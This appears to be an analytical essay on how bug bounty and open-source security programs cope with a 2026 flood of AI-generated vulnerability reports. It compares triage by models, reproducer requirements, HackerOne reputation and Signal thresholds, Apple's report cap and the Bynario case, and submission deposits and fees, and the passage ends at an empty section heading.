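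The model correctly classified 91% of the valid test reports but only 28% of the invalid ones. Its overall accuracy was 82%, below the 86% that accepting every report would have achieved. A smaller model that the researchers trained on past verdicts reached 88% accuracy but still accepted more than half of the invalid reports.

Programs mostly publish reports they have accepted, so a real queue contains far more invalid ones. If a quarter of the queue were valid and GPT-5 made mistakes at the same rates, filtering on its judgment would raise the valid share to only about 30% and discard 9% of the real flaws. GPT-5 is an old model, and a newer one would probably do better, but the task is hard partly because the text often doesn't contain the reason for rejection.

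Zheng and colleagues compiled the reasons for rejecting reports in the most common category, information disclosure, in which a system reveals data that it should keep private. Some rejected reports were spam or described something that reviewers could not reproduce. Others concerned systems outside the program, files intended to be public, harmless version numbers or placeholder passwords. Sometimes the company knew about the behavior and had chosen it as a compromise between security and convenience. A report can therefore be accurate without describing anything that the program wants to fix.

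Past decisions helped GPT-5 much more than program rules did. When given up to three similar past reports, with reasons for any rejections, it recognized 86% of the invalid reports in this category, up from 29%, and did slightly better on valid ones. A list of the systems the program covered, supplied on its own, lowered its overall accuracy from 78% to 70%. The researchers tested only one category, so the gain may not carry over to memory errors, for example, where a reviewer has to run or trace the code.

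Reviewers don't always agree. Two people submitted nearly identical proofs of concept for the same clickjacking weakness, which lets an attacker trick users into clicking on a hidden page. Palo Alto Software, which makes business-planning tools, accepted one report and fixed the weakness. Kubernetes closed the other because the attack could not trigger any sensitive action.

The first reporter had a reputation score of 8,342 and the second had 44. Across 259 pairs of similar reports with different verdicts, the reporter with the higher reputation got the better verdict in 60% of cases, and the one with the lower reputation did in 25%. Reviewers may favor people they trust, but two programs can also have good reasons to treat the same weakness differently, as the clickjacking example shows. In either case, the verdict depends on more than the report's content.

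### How much of the growth is real

HackerOne, a bounty platform that can count reports across many programs, announced in a press release on April 21, 2026, that submissions had grown 76% in a year and had reached a record in March (HackerOne, 2026). About 25% were confirmed as exploitable, a share that had held steady. Kara Sprague, the company's chief executive, concluded in McKinsey's *HackerOne CEO Kara Sprague on how AI is reshaping cybersecurity* that the increase included real vulnerabilities and was not just slop.

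The arithmetic supports Sprague. If 25 of every 100 reports were valid a year earlier and that percentage has held steady, then 44 of the 176 that arrive now are valid. Valid reports have risen by 76%, the same as the total. Unconfirmed reports have also risen, from 75 to 132, so more checking is wasted.

HackerOne's annual totals suggest that valid reports rose by less than this. HackerOne's *Hacker-Powered Security Report* (2025) counted about 84,900 valid reports in the year to June 2025. HackerOne (2026) reported 92,194 for the following year, only 9% more. The surge began in February 2026, so the full-year total dilutes it, but not enough to explain the difference. If valid reports had stayed at their old level through January and then risen by 76%, the total would have been about 112,000. On the same assumption, the published total implies a rise of about 21% from February to June.

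Some of the spring's reports may still have been waiting for a verdict in June, and the company may not define "valid" and "confirmed exploitable" the same way. The number of real reports clearly grew, but 76% is probably too high for the whole surge. HackerOne also had something to sell, since the April release announced a service for identifying which reported vulnerabilities are exploitable.

Submissions have kept rising. HackerOne's *H1 Platform Delivers Continuous Threat Exposure Management at AI Scale* reports that they were up 92% from a year earlier in June, and Lee (2026), in *Navigating the AI Wave*, puts the rise at 130% in the third quarter. Lee, who runs HackerOne's triage operation, writes that the ratio of good reports to bad is improving, but gives no figure.

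Bugcrowd's triage queue, by contrast, grew by 334% in three weeks that spring, almost entirely because of low-quality submissions with thin evidence and no real validation. This figure isn't comparable with HackerOne's, because a queue can grow much faster than submissions when the people working through it fall behind. But it does show that a steady average on one platform doesn't guarantee the same mix of reports in a particular channel.

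### Detecting AI authorship

Rejecting everything written by AI would have done curl little harm in the spring of 2025. In a May 2025 post quoted by Willison, Stenberg said that the project had not yet received a valid security report made with AI's help. Less than a year later, a perfect detector of AI writing would have flagged almost every report to curl, including nearly all the good ones.

Fully automated reports were sometimes better than average even in 2025. In a five-month review, HackerOne found that 49% of the reports from "hackbots", autonomous programs that search for vulnerabilities, were valid, about twice the share it reported for all submissions in 2026. The hackbots did best on simple, well-known kinds of flaw, so the higher share doesn't show that they were better researchers. But a ban on AI-generated reports would have removed a productive source of valid ones. It would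 also have affected many human researchers, since writing reports was their most common use of AI, chosen by 69% in the company's survey.

No perfect detector of AI-written text is available. One common method measures how predictable a text is to a language model, on the theory that people write less predictably than machines. But human-written security reports also look predictable, because they follow templates and contain standard phrases and error logs. *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* warns that detectors would therefore penalize legitimate researchers. It also cites a proof by Sadasivan and colleagues that, as AI text comes to resemble human text, the performance of any statistical detector approaches that of random guessing.

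Watermarking nudges a model toward certain words in a pattern that software can later recognize. This is harder in code than in ordinary prose because a line of code often has only one correct next word, and a nudge can break the reproducer, the code that demonstrates the bug. Digital signatures avoid this problem by identifying who submitted a report, but they don't show whether the report is true.

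Bugcrowd decided not to reject AI-generated submissions, because detection produces too many false positives and some of the best research now uses AI. Liu and colleagues also advise maintainers to judge a report's technical content rather than whether AI was involved. They still want reporters to disclose what AI did, so that maintainers can separate what a person saw from what a model inferred. That is a reasonable use for disclosure, but curl found that people stopped disclosing AI use once admitting it brought extra scrutiny.

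### Asking for a reproducer, a version and a person

If a report's text is weak evidence that it is real, and its authorship is even weaker evidence, the recipient can ask for something to run. Bugcrowd argues that people should not spend attention on a report unless it includes a reproducible proof of concept or some other claim that a machine can check. GitHub's *Raising the bar* similarly requires bounty reports to include a working proof of concept that demonstrates real impact and that the reporter has checked before submission, whatever tool produced it. Liu's team would also ask for the exact version tested and a person who is responsible for the report and can answer questions about it.

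A reproducer makes the sender do some of the work and gives the recipient a first test that may take minutes, where reading the code takes hours. The recipient has to run it on its own copy of the software, because anyone can invent the output, as the sender of curl's false HTTP/3 report did. Running a stranger's code is risky, so the test belongs on an isolated machine.

The version requirement lets the recipient repeat the test under the same conditions. It doesn't help predict which reports are real, because in Liu's data, reports that omitted the version and environment were just as likely to be valid as those that included them. Running the reproducer on the latest release as well can expose recycled reports. Developers often fix vulnerabilities without announcing them, and a model can present a fixed vulnerability as a new discovery. No public record will contradict the claim, but the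 failure won't occur on current code.

The person behind a report can supply what it leaves out. Liu's team found that maintainers used AI in about 2% of cases for most kinds of work but in only 0.65% of requests for information, presumably because only the reporter knows what happened on the reporter's machine. The team also suggests that many AI-discovered reports close without a verdict partly because they lack a responsible contact. HackerOne and Bugcrowd both hold the submitter responsible for a report's quality, even if a tool wrote it.

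A named person can still paste questions into a chatbot and send back the answers, as curl's reporter apparently did in December 2023. Answers are harder to fake when the question requires another test. A maintainer could ask what happens with a particular option switched off, then run the same test to check the answer. This takes the maintainer's time too, so it makes sense only after the reproducer has run.

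Liu's team followed their own advice in 53 reports of bugs that AI had found through fuzzing, a method that feeds a program many generated inputs until something fails. Each report gave the tested version, the affected component, a minimal reproducer, the commands to run it and the resulting error trace. The submitters reran every reproducer on the latest code. Colleagues then checked whether the test itself had caused the failure by using the software incorrectly.

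Maintainers accepted 37 of the reports, rejected two and had not decided on the other 14. The researchers compare this 69.81% acceptance rate with 25.51% for all AI-discovered reports in their data, but much of that gap comes from reports without a verdict. Among decided reports, the rates are 95% and 68%. Fuzzing also tends to produce good reports, since 73% of the decided fuzzing reports in the full dataset were valid. The fairest comparison is therefore probably 95% with 73%, and the 95% comes from a small number of reports by specialists who had colleagues to check their work. Nobody has yet published a trial in which a channel introduced these requirements and measured how the reports it received changed.

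### When reproducers are cheap too

AI can write both the prose of a report and its reproducer, and half the respondents to HackerOne's 2025 survey used it for proofs of concept. An invented failure is the easiest fake to catch, because it doesn't occur when the recipient runs the test. A test that produces a real failure for the wrong reason takes longer to catch, because someone has to read the test to see why the program crashes. The test might call a function in a way that the documentation forbids, or free memory that the library later uses, which the report then presents as a bug in the library. The internal reviewers of the 53 reports were looking for this kind of mistake.

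Some reproducers work exactly as described but demonstrate something minor, as did most of those that OSS Scanner sent to curl. They show that the software fails, but not that an attacker could gain anything from it.

Suppose the team from the earlier worked example, which has 40 hours a week and needs three hours for each full examination, receives 40 reports, two of them real. Running the reproducer in each report takes 15 minutes, or ten hours in total. If nine in ten of the false reports fail this check, about six reports remain, and the team can examine them all in roughly 17 hours. If senders learn to write misleading reproducers and only half of the false reports fail, 21 remain and need 63 hours, more than twice the 30 hours the team has left. If the reports resemble OSS Scanner's, nearly all of them pass, and the team needs close to 120 hours.

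Requiring a reproducer works well against invented flaws, less well against misleading tests, and hardly at all against large numbers of genuine but minor bugs. Reporters who test carefully have already removed many of the invented flaws, so the requirement helps less as reports improve. A strict reproducer rule would have helped curl much more in 2025 than in late 2026.

Recipients can automate some of the checking. Lee writes that HackerOne's agents for reproducing vulnerabilities are still improving. *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* proposes running several automatic checks on each claim before a person sees it, but acknowledges gaps in all of them. Code-scanning tools can miss memory errors that depend on a complicated arrangement of data, and an AI-written test may never reach the code it is meant to test. Someone who knows these gaps could write a false report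 that no automatic check can refute. A team should therefore treat a failed automatic check as a reason to ask for a better reproducer, at least when the claimed flaw would be serious.

Requiring steps to reproduce also excludes people with real problems. In Liu's data, maintainers accepted 45% of the decided reports that lacked such steps. Those were mostly ordinary bugs, but a user who sees private data appear once, or a crash that depends on timing, may also be unable to reproduce it. It seems fair to ask more of someone who used AI to search the source code, since that person has the code and can run a test. When someone runs into a failure during ordinary use, a channel may only be able to reasonably ask for the version, the original logs and a willingness to answer questions. However, logs are easy to fake, and a sender who knows about this exception can claim to have found the failure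 by accident.

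## Reputation scores, vouching and quotas

When recipients can't learn much from a report's text, they can use the sender's reputation, meaning the quality of their past reports, to decide how much attention to give it. Checking a sender's record takes seconds and helps even when the flaw is hard to reproduce. It also addresses the complaint of experienced researchers such as Shubham Shah that overloaded programs no longer distinguish them from strangers.

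### How HackerOne keeps score

HackerOne gives each account two main numbers. The older one is reputation, a running total of points. According to HackerOne's *Reputation*, a new account starts with 100 points, and each report adds or subtracts points depending on the program's verdict. HackerOne calls a report "triaged" once it has passed the first checks and "informative" if it contains useful information but needs no fix.

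| Verdict on the report | Points |
|---|---|
| Triaged or resolved | +7 |
| Duplicate of a resolved report that was not yet public | +2 |
| Informative | 0 |
| Not applicable | −5 |
| Duplicate of a public or "not applicable" report | −5 |
| Spam | −10 |

A bounty adds another 10 to 50 points, depending on how it compares with the program's average payment. The total can't fall below zero, and a high total makes the account eligible for private programs.

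A running total favors people who send many reports. HackerOne acknowledged in *Expanding Reputation* that quantity could hide quality, and added a second number called Signal. Signal is the average number of points per report, excluding bounty points, so it runs from −10 to 7. HackerOne's *Signal & Impact* gives the example of Alice and Bob, who both have 141 reputation points. Alice's Signal is 4.6 and Bob's is 2.09, because more of her reports were valid.

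HackerOne calculates Signal only for people with more than three closed reports. Someone with two resolved reports and two "not applicable" ones has a Signal of (7 + 7 − 5 − 5) ÷ 4, or 1.0. Duplicates, informative reports and reports that the sender closed don't count.

Leaving informative reports out of the score made sense when they were a minor nuisance, but it hides much of the work that accurate scanners now create. Suppose OSS Scanner had sent its 45 findings to curl through HackerOne, and curl had closed the 36 ordinary bugs as informative and the four non-bugs as not applicable. Only nine reports would count, five of them valid. The sender's Signal would be about 1.7, a respectable score, even though 40 of its 45 claims of a vulnerability were wrong.

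### Thresholds and trial reports

Programs can set a minimum Signal anywhere from −1.0 to 7.0, or set no minimum. HackerOne's *Signal Requirements* explains that only the last 365 days count and describes what each level does. The middle column below is derived from the points above, assuming the program closes every invalid report as not applicable.

| Minimum Signal | Share of counted reports that must be valid | HackerOne's description |
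|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 33% | Excludes only people with a consistently negative recent record |
| 0.0 | 42% | The usual default |
| 1.0 | 50% | A good start for new programs or teams that want fewer reports |
| 3.0 | 67% | Only a minority of active researchers score higher |

People below the minimum can still send trial reports. Under the current rules in HackerOne's *Restricted from Submissions*, each person gets three, shared across all the programs whose minimum they don't meet. They get all three back as soon as any program accepts any of their reports, and one back if they submit a duplicate of a valid report that wasn't yet public. Otherwise, they must wait 90 days after sending the third before sending more. Programs can also limit how many trial reports one person has open at a time, and some don't allow them at all.

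A reporter who is always wrong can therefore send about a dozen reports a year to all of these programs combined, while one who keeps finding real flaws can send far more if the programs read them promptly.

Node.js adopted a minimum Signal of 1.0 after a surge of reports last winter. NodeSource's *Understanding Node.js' New Signal Requirement for Security Reports* says that newcomers can first discuss a possible vulnerability with the security team in the OpenJS Foundation's Slack chat. This lets an expert without a HackerOne record reach the team, but people can paste chatbot output into Slack as easily as into a form. NodeSource doesn't say how many reports arrived after the change, so the effect is unclear.

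GitHub (2026) added a Signal requirement to its public bounty in July. The company said newcomers would get up to four initial submissions, one more than HackerOne's current rules allow.

### Invitations and vouching

At the same time, GitHub set up a permanent invitation-only program. A researcher qualifies with one critical finding, two high-severity, four medium or seven low. Members get faster responses and higher payments. A critical flaw earns at least $30,000, compared with $10,000 in the public program, and a low-severity one earns $1,000, compared with $250. GitHub kept the public program partly so that new researchers could qualify for the private one.

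Lee writes that public programs felt this year's surge more than private ones because anyone with a scanning tool can submit to them. But a developer that listens only to invited researchers depends on people it already knows. GitHub's entry criteria are also weak because they count good findings and ignore bad ones, much as HackerOne's original total did. The Signal requirement partly compensates by limiting how many wrong guesses a newcomer can make before reaching seven low-severity findings.

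Vouching helps people without a track record get their reports considered. A trusted member reads a newcomer's report, or knows the newcomer's work, and asks the recipient to take the report seriously. The member does some of the checking and loses credibility if the report turns out to be junk. Vouching for a single report is safer than vouching for a person, because one careless endorsement of a person could admit hundreds of bad reports. Vouching favors people with connections, because a talented stranger may not know anyone to ask.

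Joint reports on HackerOne can serve a similar purpose to vouching, which the platform doesn't list among the ways to regain trial reports. Each collaborator on a report receives the full reputation points for its verdict, so an established researcher can check a newcomer's finding, submit it with them and help them start a record. Friends could also use this rule to raise the score of someone who did none of the work. It is still unknown how well vouching would hold up under a flood of security reports.

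### Can a record predict the next report?

Reputation is useful if reporters keep one identity, if those who have been accurate stay accurate, and if a bad record has consequences for the reporter. These assumptions were fairly safe when every report took days of work.

Many of the people sending junk reports don't keep a single account. Bugcrowd saw large numbers of poor reports from new or rotating accounts, and found people using several accounts to get around bans or spread out their submissions. Some of these accounts appeared to belong to security companies that sent in thin reports and used Bugcrowd's triage verdicts to teach AI models what counts as a valid report. Rejecting a report does little to deter such a company, because it can use rejections as training data too.

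HackerOne's formula also gives people with bad records a reason to open new accounts. Twenty "not applicable" verdicts take a new account from 100 points to zero, but the same person can open another account and start at 100 again. Programs with a threshold give newcomers and people with a very low Signal the same three trial reports. Without identity checks, a person with ten accounts could send 30 trial reports at once.

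Both platforms now verify people's identities before letting them report to most paid programs. Bugcrowd's *Verifying Your Identity* requires a live selfie and a passport, identity card or driver's license. This should make throwaway accounts much harder to use, although a company could still have every employee verify an account. The checks protect unpaid programs, such as curl's, much less because people can still report to them without verifying.

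Since Bugcrowd intends the check to happen only once, someone could also verify an account, build up its record and sell it. Bugcrowd doesn't mention this in its descriptions of abuse, and it may be rare.

Farming a reputation is easier, because a minor flaw earns the same seven points as a critical one before bounties are counted, and Signal doesn't include bounties. A person can collect easy findings from little-known programs, then use the score to send speculative reports to one that pays well. HackerOne limits this a little by giving no reputation for reports to its most basic unpaid programs.

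An expert can also have a low score or none. Three trial reports are enough for a specialist who has found one serious flaw, if the program accepts trial reports. A specialist who has found 20 has to wait for the first verdicts before sending more. Early scores are also unreliable. If the minimum score is 1.0, someone with four counted reports needs at least two valid ones to qualify. A person who is right 30% of the time has a 35% chance of qualifying, while a person who is right 70% of the time has an 8% chance of failing to qualify.

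AI has most weakened the assumption that people who have reported accurately will keep doing so. The invented buffer overflow that wasted Stenberg's day in December 2023 came from someone with a decent HackerOne record, so a modest reputation threshold would probably have let it through. An agent using an account with a similar record can submit many more such reports.

Suppose a researcher has had 20 reports accepted in the past year and none rejected, which gives a perfect Signal of 7. The researcher then lets an unreliable AI agent send 200 false reports over a weekend. Signal falls only as the program closes reports, so all 200 arrive with that perfect score. If the program requires a Signal of at least 1.0, its team has to reject 21 of the reports as not applicable before the account falls below the minimum. At three hours each, that takes 63 hours, and the other 179 reports are already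 in the queue. If the team marked the reports as spam instead, the account would fall below the minimum after 11.

The 365-day window has a similar problem. Lee dates the start of AI-driven volume to February 2026 and says HackerOne relied partly on Signal requirements to manage it from April to June. In those months, most of the year covered by each score fell before February, so many scores reflected what researchers could do without the new tools. The scores are more relevant now, but a researcher can still switch tools suddenly. A program would be wise to stop trusting a researcher's score when they suddenly start sending ten times as many reports.

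There is little direct evidence of how well these scores predict whether a report is sound. HackerOne says that a higher Signal score means a greater likelihood of a sound report, but gives no figures. Zheng and colleagues found that senders with higher reputations received better verdicts, but this may be because reviewers trusted those senders more. A better test would hide the sender's record until the reviewer had decided.

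### Limiting how much anyone can send

A quota limits how many reports a person can send or have open, regardless of the reports' quality. Unlike a reputation score, it therefore works when an accurate person sends more reports than the team can handle, or when an account's behavior has changed faster than its score. A limit of five open reports would have stopped the agent above after its first five.

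A quota also gives senders a reason to sort their findings before reporting them. Someone with 50 findings and a quota of five will want to test them first and send the best ones. This works less well if the sender can't judge which findings matter to the developer.

Bugcrowd limits only accounts with poor results, and lets them send more once their existing reports have been triaged. HackerOne's trial reports also act as a quota for people without a good enough record. Apple's limit applies to researchers more generally.

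If a report counts against a quota until the developer releases a fix, the quota is hardest on the people whose reports are most accurate. A baseless report might be closed in a day, while a report of a real flaw could take up a place for months. Freeing the place after triage, as Bugcrowd does, avoids this.

### Apple and Bynario

In June 2026 Apple capped the number of new reports a researcher can have open at once. Anyone who reaches the cap has to wait 30 days before filing again, but can ask for a higher limit at any time. Apple has not disclosed the cap's size (Ticong, 2026, *Apple Caps Open Bug-Bounty Reports After Surge in Unvalidated AI Findings*).

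The cap became widely known in early August, when the Financial Times reported on Bynario, a seven-person Italian security startup. According to MacRumors' *Apple Limits Bug Bounty Submissions After Flood of AI Slop* (2026), Bynario sent Apple eight reports in 2025, then used ChatGPT in 2026 to find more than 50 flaws in macOS within three weeks. It had filed five reports that year when it hit the cap. The flaws it then couldn't report included a privilege-escalation exploit, which lets an attacker turn limited access to a Mac into full control.

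Bynario's co-founder, Alfredo Pesoli, estimated that the exploit could sell for $100,000 to $200,000 on the criminal market (Cluley, 2026, *Apple's bug bounty program is drowning in so much AI slop*). Apple contacted Bynario because of the newspaper's reporting and has since received the details.

Press accounts disagree about what Apple blocked. TechSpot's *AI is flooding Apple with fake bug reports* (2026) says the quota at first stopped Bynario from filing five reports, including one about CVE-2026-43760, a flaw in Screen Sharing, which lets people control a Mac from another computer. 9to5Mac's *Apple caps security bug reports amid surge in AI-generated findings* and MacRumors say Bynario filed the five reports before the block. Cluley writes that Bynario submitted more than 50.

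The exploit in the news, which Bynario couldn't report, was probably not CVE-2026-43760. A timeline in *No Country for Old Passwords* (2026), by the security company Calif, shows that Apple received a report of CVE-2026-43760 before July 27 and fixed it that day. Apple was still reviewing Bynario's blocked findings in August. The cap may still have delayed the Screen Sharing report for some weeks in June or July.

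Pesoli was finding flaws that mattered. On August 6, Apple released an emergency update for another weakness in Screen Sharing, which could let an attacker on the network connect without a valid password. *About the security content of macOS Tahoe 26.6.1* (2026) credits him with it. By August 12, attackers were using it to take over Macs and install cryptocurrency-mining software, according to *Inside the screensharingd bugs* (Fitzl, 2026). Neither Apple nor Fitzl connects this flaw with the cap.

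Apple's cap worked as designed, but it stopped a small team with a record of real findings. If the limit was five reports and Bynario had to wait 30 days between batches, sending 50 would have taken about nine months. Checking all 50 at three hours each would have taken 150 hours. That is a lot of time for a volunteer project, but not for a company that offers up to $2 million for a single exploit chain, so a quota like Apple's is easier to defend at QEMU or curl.

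Apple says researchers can easily request a higher limit, and it isn't clear whether Bynario had done so before the newspaper got involved. Allowing requests is a sensible safeguard, but someone has to decide which to grant. Calling a flaw critical won't help much, since people who report bugs tend to do that anyway. A working reproducer or a good track record would be more convincing, so a well-run quota probably needs to take reputation into account. For example, Apple could have raised Bynario's limit after its earlier reports proved accurate.

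Cluley worries that frustrated researchers will sell to exploit brokers, who buy details of flaws and impose no caps. Bynario went to a newspaper instead, so its case doesn't show this happening. But researchers don't have to report flaws, and a developer that makes reporting harder will rarely find out who gave up. The researcher Pedro Vilaça found a third weakness in Screen Sharing, which let an attacker in without a password or username, and never told Apple. Apple's July update happened to fix it. Calif doesn't give his reasons, and they may have had nothing to do with the cap.

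### Ranking the queue or refusing entry

A program can use reputation to decide whose reports to read first, or whose to accept at all. Suppose the team from the earlier example, which can examine 13 reports a week, receives 40 reports, six of them real. Five of the real reports are among the ten from people with good records, and the sixth is among the 30 from strangers.

| Policy | Reports examined | Real flaws found, on average | Expert hours |
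|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 13 | 1.95 | 39 |
| Known reporters first | 13 | 5.1 | 39 |
| Known reporters only | 10 | 5 | 30 |

The team finds more than twice as many real flaws when it uses reputation, either to rank reports or to refuse those from strangers, as when it reads in random order. Ranking helps it find only slightly more than refusal does, because it has time to read just three of the strangers' 30 reports. If every week is like this, most strangers wait without ever getting an answer, and they might be better off with a refusal that sends them to a national agency or another channel.

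Ranking reports by reputation is still better than refusing all reports from strangers, provided the team sets aside some time for them. The team can examine a few strangers' reports at random, or move one up when its reproducer works. This gives new people a chance to build a record and shows the team whether strangers' reports are improving. A program that refuses them all can't measure how many valid reports it rejects.

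HackerOne's routing system matches reports to analysts by skill, severity and the sender's Signal. In October, one of the busiest months on record, its staff validated 92% of new critical reports within 24 hours. HackerOne had also hired more people and automated some closures, so routing may explain only part of that speed. The figure also doesn't show how long an unknown sender with a less severe report waited.

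Refusing reports from accounts without a high enough score hurts anonymous reporters more than ranking those reports lower, but the effect depends on the kind of anonymity they need. Signal is based on an account's history, so someone who keeps the same alias can build a good score without revealing their identity to the program. Someone who wants to report once and disappear has no history, so ranking puts their report near the bottom, and a threshold without trial reports blocks it.

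Identity checks exclude anyone who won't show the platform an official document, even if their alias has an excellent record. HackerOne and Bugcrowd have reduced this harm by leaving unpaid programs open to people who refuse the check. These people can usually still report a flaw if the developer runs such a program. This is a fair compromise for someone who mainly wants to avoid publicity, but an employee reporting on their own company may need stronger protection. Newcomers could also put down a deposit to show that they believe their own report, but the payment might reveal who they are.

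## Deposits, fees and the removal of rewards

A deposit lets a stranger back a report with money instead of a track record. The reporter gets the money back if the recipient accepts the report and loses it if the recipient rejects the report as invalid. A fee is simpler, because the reporter never gets it back. A program can also lower or remove its rewards. Wrong reports are then still free to send, but a lucky guess earns less.

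### When a report is worth sending

Suppose a reporter believes that a report has a chance *p* of being valid. The program pays a reward *B* for a valid report and keeps a deposit *D* from the sender of an invalid one. Preparing and sending the report takes effort worth *c*. On average, the reporter gains *pB* − (1 − *p*)*D* − *c*, so sending the report pays if

*p* ≥ (*D* + *c*) / (*B* + *D*)

With a reward of $500, effort worth $1 and no deposit, the threshold is 0.2%. Someone can send 500 reports, have one accepted and break even, while the recipient spends 1,500 hours checking them at three hours each. A $50 deposit raises the threshold to 9.3%. If the recipient also wrongly rejects a fifth of valid reports, the reporter's chance of a reward falls from *p* to 0.8*p*, and the threshold rises to 11.6%.

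Many people who report flaws to open-source projects receive only public credit. If that credit is worth $20 to them, a $50 deposit raises the threshold to 73%, even if triage makes no mistakes. To match the paid program's 9.3% threshold, an unpaid program could require a deposit of only about 94 cents.

The table gives the average gain per report for three kinds of sender.

| Chance that the report is valid | $500 reward, no deposit | $500 reward, $50 deposit | $20 credit, no deposit | $20 credit, $50 deposit |
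|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $4.00 | −$45.50 | −$0.80 | −$50.30 |
| 30% | $149 | $114 | $5 | −$30 |
| 90% | $449 | $444 | $17 | $12 |

For a paid program, the deposit looks better than abolishing the reward. It makes guessing very expensive but costs the careful researcher only about $5 a report, compared with $432 if the reward is abolished. But the deposit harms an unpaid program. A volunteer who is right 30% of the time would expect to lose $30 on each report, despite being more accurate than the average sender on HackerOne, where programs confirm about 25% of reports.

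A deposit also gives people a reason to test their findings before reporting them. Suppose a reporter thinks a finding has a 10% chance of being real and could find out with a test. If sending a report takes $1 worth of effort, the test is worth at most 90 cents without a deposit, because it only saves the effort of sending a bad report. If the reporter would also lose a $50 deposit on a bad report, the test is worth up to about $46.

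Deposits deter weak reports less as rewards grow. If a critical vulnerability earns $10,000, as it did at curl, a report needs only a 0.5% chance of earning that reward to be worth a $50 deposit.

The formula also assumes that reporters know how likely they are to be right. Someone who is 90% sure of a bad report because a chatbot misled them will still put down $50. Losing the money may make them more careful next time, but it doesn't prevent the first bad report.

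### Postage for email

The idea of charging strangers to send a message comes from efforts to reduce junk email. In *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail* (1992), Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed that a sender's computer solve a moderately hard puzzle for each message, with an answer the recipient's computer could check almost instantly. A spammer sending millions of messages would need a lot of computing time, while an ordinary user would barely be inconvenienced.

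Adam Back's Hashcash, announced in 1997, put this into practice. The sender's computer tries one number after another until a hash function, applied to the number and the recipient's address, gives an output that starts with a required count of zero bits. Finding a number that gives 20 zero bits takes about a million attempts on average, but the recipient can check it by running the function once.

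Ben Laurie and Richard Clayton objected in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work* (2004) that no level of difficulty would work. They calculated how hard the puzzles would have to be to make spam unprofitable, and how hard they would have to be if spammers solved them on hijacked computers. The answers were similar, and when they compared them with data from a large internet provider, they found that puzzles that hard would prevent significant numbers of legitimate senders from sending their normal volume of email.

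The objection is weaker for flaw reports in one respect, because most people send very few and could tolerate a much higher price per report than per email. But computing power is a strange form of payment. To reach a 9.3% threshold with a $500 reward, each puzzle would have to cost about $45, or nearly a day of computing on a chip rented at $2 an hour. Accurate reporters would have to pay this too, and nobody would collect the money as a fee. Spending the same day testing a reproducer would at least produce something useful.

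If senders must solve a computational puzzle before their reports are read, the time they need also varies enormously with their equipment. In the forum thread under *Closing the ZCG Vulnerability Bounty Program* (2026), from the Community Grants Committee of the cryptocurrency Zcash, a participant told a reporter to solve a Hashcash-style puzzle with 73 zero bits before anyone would read the report. This was apparently bait for a suspected bot, not a real policy. The puzzle would take about 9 × 10²¹ attempts. Several dozen specialized bitcoin-mining machines could finish in about a week, but a laptop would need millions of years.

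### Bonds that the recipient can keep

Thede Loder, Marshall Van Alstyne and Rick Wash proposed in *An Economic Answer to Unsolicited Communication* (2004) that unknown senders post a monetary bond with each message. The recipient reads the message and then decides whether to keep the bond or return it.

They argued that this can sometimes leave recipients better off than a free filter that never makes a mistake. A bond makes use of what senders know about the value of their own messages, whereas a filter can judge only the message. A bond can also compensate recipients for reading messages that turn out to be worthless. The argument fits flaw reports quite well, because the sender often knows whether anyone has tested the claim. The compensation would be modest, though. Contrast Security's figures, quoted earlier, put expert time at about $72 an hour, so a $50 deposit would pay for about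 40 minutes of checking.

Aron Laszka, Mingyi Zhao and Jens Grossklags applied similar economics to bounties in *Banishing Misaligned Incentives for Validating Reports in Bug-Bounty Platforms* (2016). They modeled how much effort researchers put into checking a finding before they send it, and analyzed existing remedies such as requiring a minimum accuracy or limiting how often someone can report. These rules push everyone toward the same standard, even though some people can check their findings much more easily than others. They proposed an incentive that would let each researcher choose how much checking to do.

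Bram Cohen, who created the file-sharing system BitTorrent, has proposed deposits specifically to deal with AI-generated reports. Cohen argues in *Bug Bounty Submissions Should Require Deposits* that a report with a 1% chance of being right used to be rare, because working out a possible attack took far more effort than checking it. Answering follow-up questions also used to take the sender some effort. Robinson told Axios that many reporters now lack the basic knowledge to answer such questions.

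Cohen suggests a deposit of about $100, with a generous refund for anyone who made an honest mistake. By the formula above, $100 makes a report with a 1% chance of earning the reward unprofitable if the reward is below $10,000. But if every apparently honest report gets a refund, a guesser who can sound honest loses nothing. Cohen also expects arguments about who was honest. If there are too many, he would replace the deposit with a fee that the recipient may choose to return.

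### Programs that already charge

Several programs, nearly all for cryptocurrency software, now charge for submitting reports. Code4rena's *Bounties*, HackenProof's *Report Submission Requirements*, Cantina's *Deposits for Bounty Submissions* and the Ethereum Foundation's instructions for AI agents describe different terms. USDC is a digital token worth one US dollar, and ether is Ethereum's own currency.

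| Program | Charge per report | When the reporter gets it back |
|---|---|---|
| Code4rena | 25 USDC | The report is valid, or the developer decides not to fix the problem |
| HackenProof | Set by each program that charges | The program pays a bounty, or the report duplicates a valid one |
| Cantina | Set by each program that charges, with $10 and $100 as examples | Always, unless Cantina judges the report low-effort or AI-generated |
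| Ethereum Foundation | A small amount of ether, which the payment destroys | Never |

Immunefi's *Where 92% of Web3's Critical Bugs Are Reported* also advertises "pay-to-submit pricing" as a way to keep out spam. None of these programs appears to have published figures on what happened to its reports after it began charging, so there is no direct evidence that deposits work. The Ethereum Foundation requires the payment, but its submission form still warns of slow replies because of a large increase in reports. The increase might have been larger without the charge, so the warning doesn't show that the charge failed.

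Each program has tried to make its terms fair. Code4rena gives refunds for problems that the developer won't fix, which protects people who report accurately but misjudge what the developer cares about. HackenProof returns the fee for duplicates because the reporter found a real problem. Sherlock, another cryptocurrency platform, keeps the deposit if the bug was already public or appeared in an earlier audit. That is reasonable if the reporter could have looked it up, but reporters can't see earlier reports in a private queue. If 30% of otherwise valid reports lost their deposits as duplicates, the 9.3% threshold would rise to about 13%.

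Cantina's rules are gentler on honest mistakes because reporters lose no money over an ordinary rejection. Its earlier terms also made people forfeit their deposits for deliberately exaggerating severity, which addresses the problem of reporters calling every bug critical. But taking money because a report looks AI-generated is risky without a reliable detector. The Ethereum Foundation takes the more practical approach of accepting that AI agents help with reports and giving them a checklist for testing a claim before anyone pays to submit it.

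Cryptocurrency researchers usually already have a digital wallet, and they often compete for large rewards. One program on Immunefi pays at least $10,000 for a critical bug. At that reward, a $25 deposit sets the threshold at about 0.3%, close to the 0.2% for a $500 bounty without a deposit. If deposits do reduce junk in such programs, the hassle of setting up the payment may matter as much as the money.

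### Who can pay, and who keeps the money

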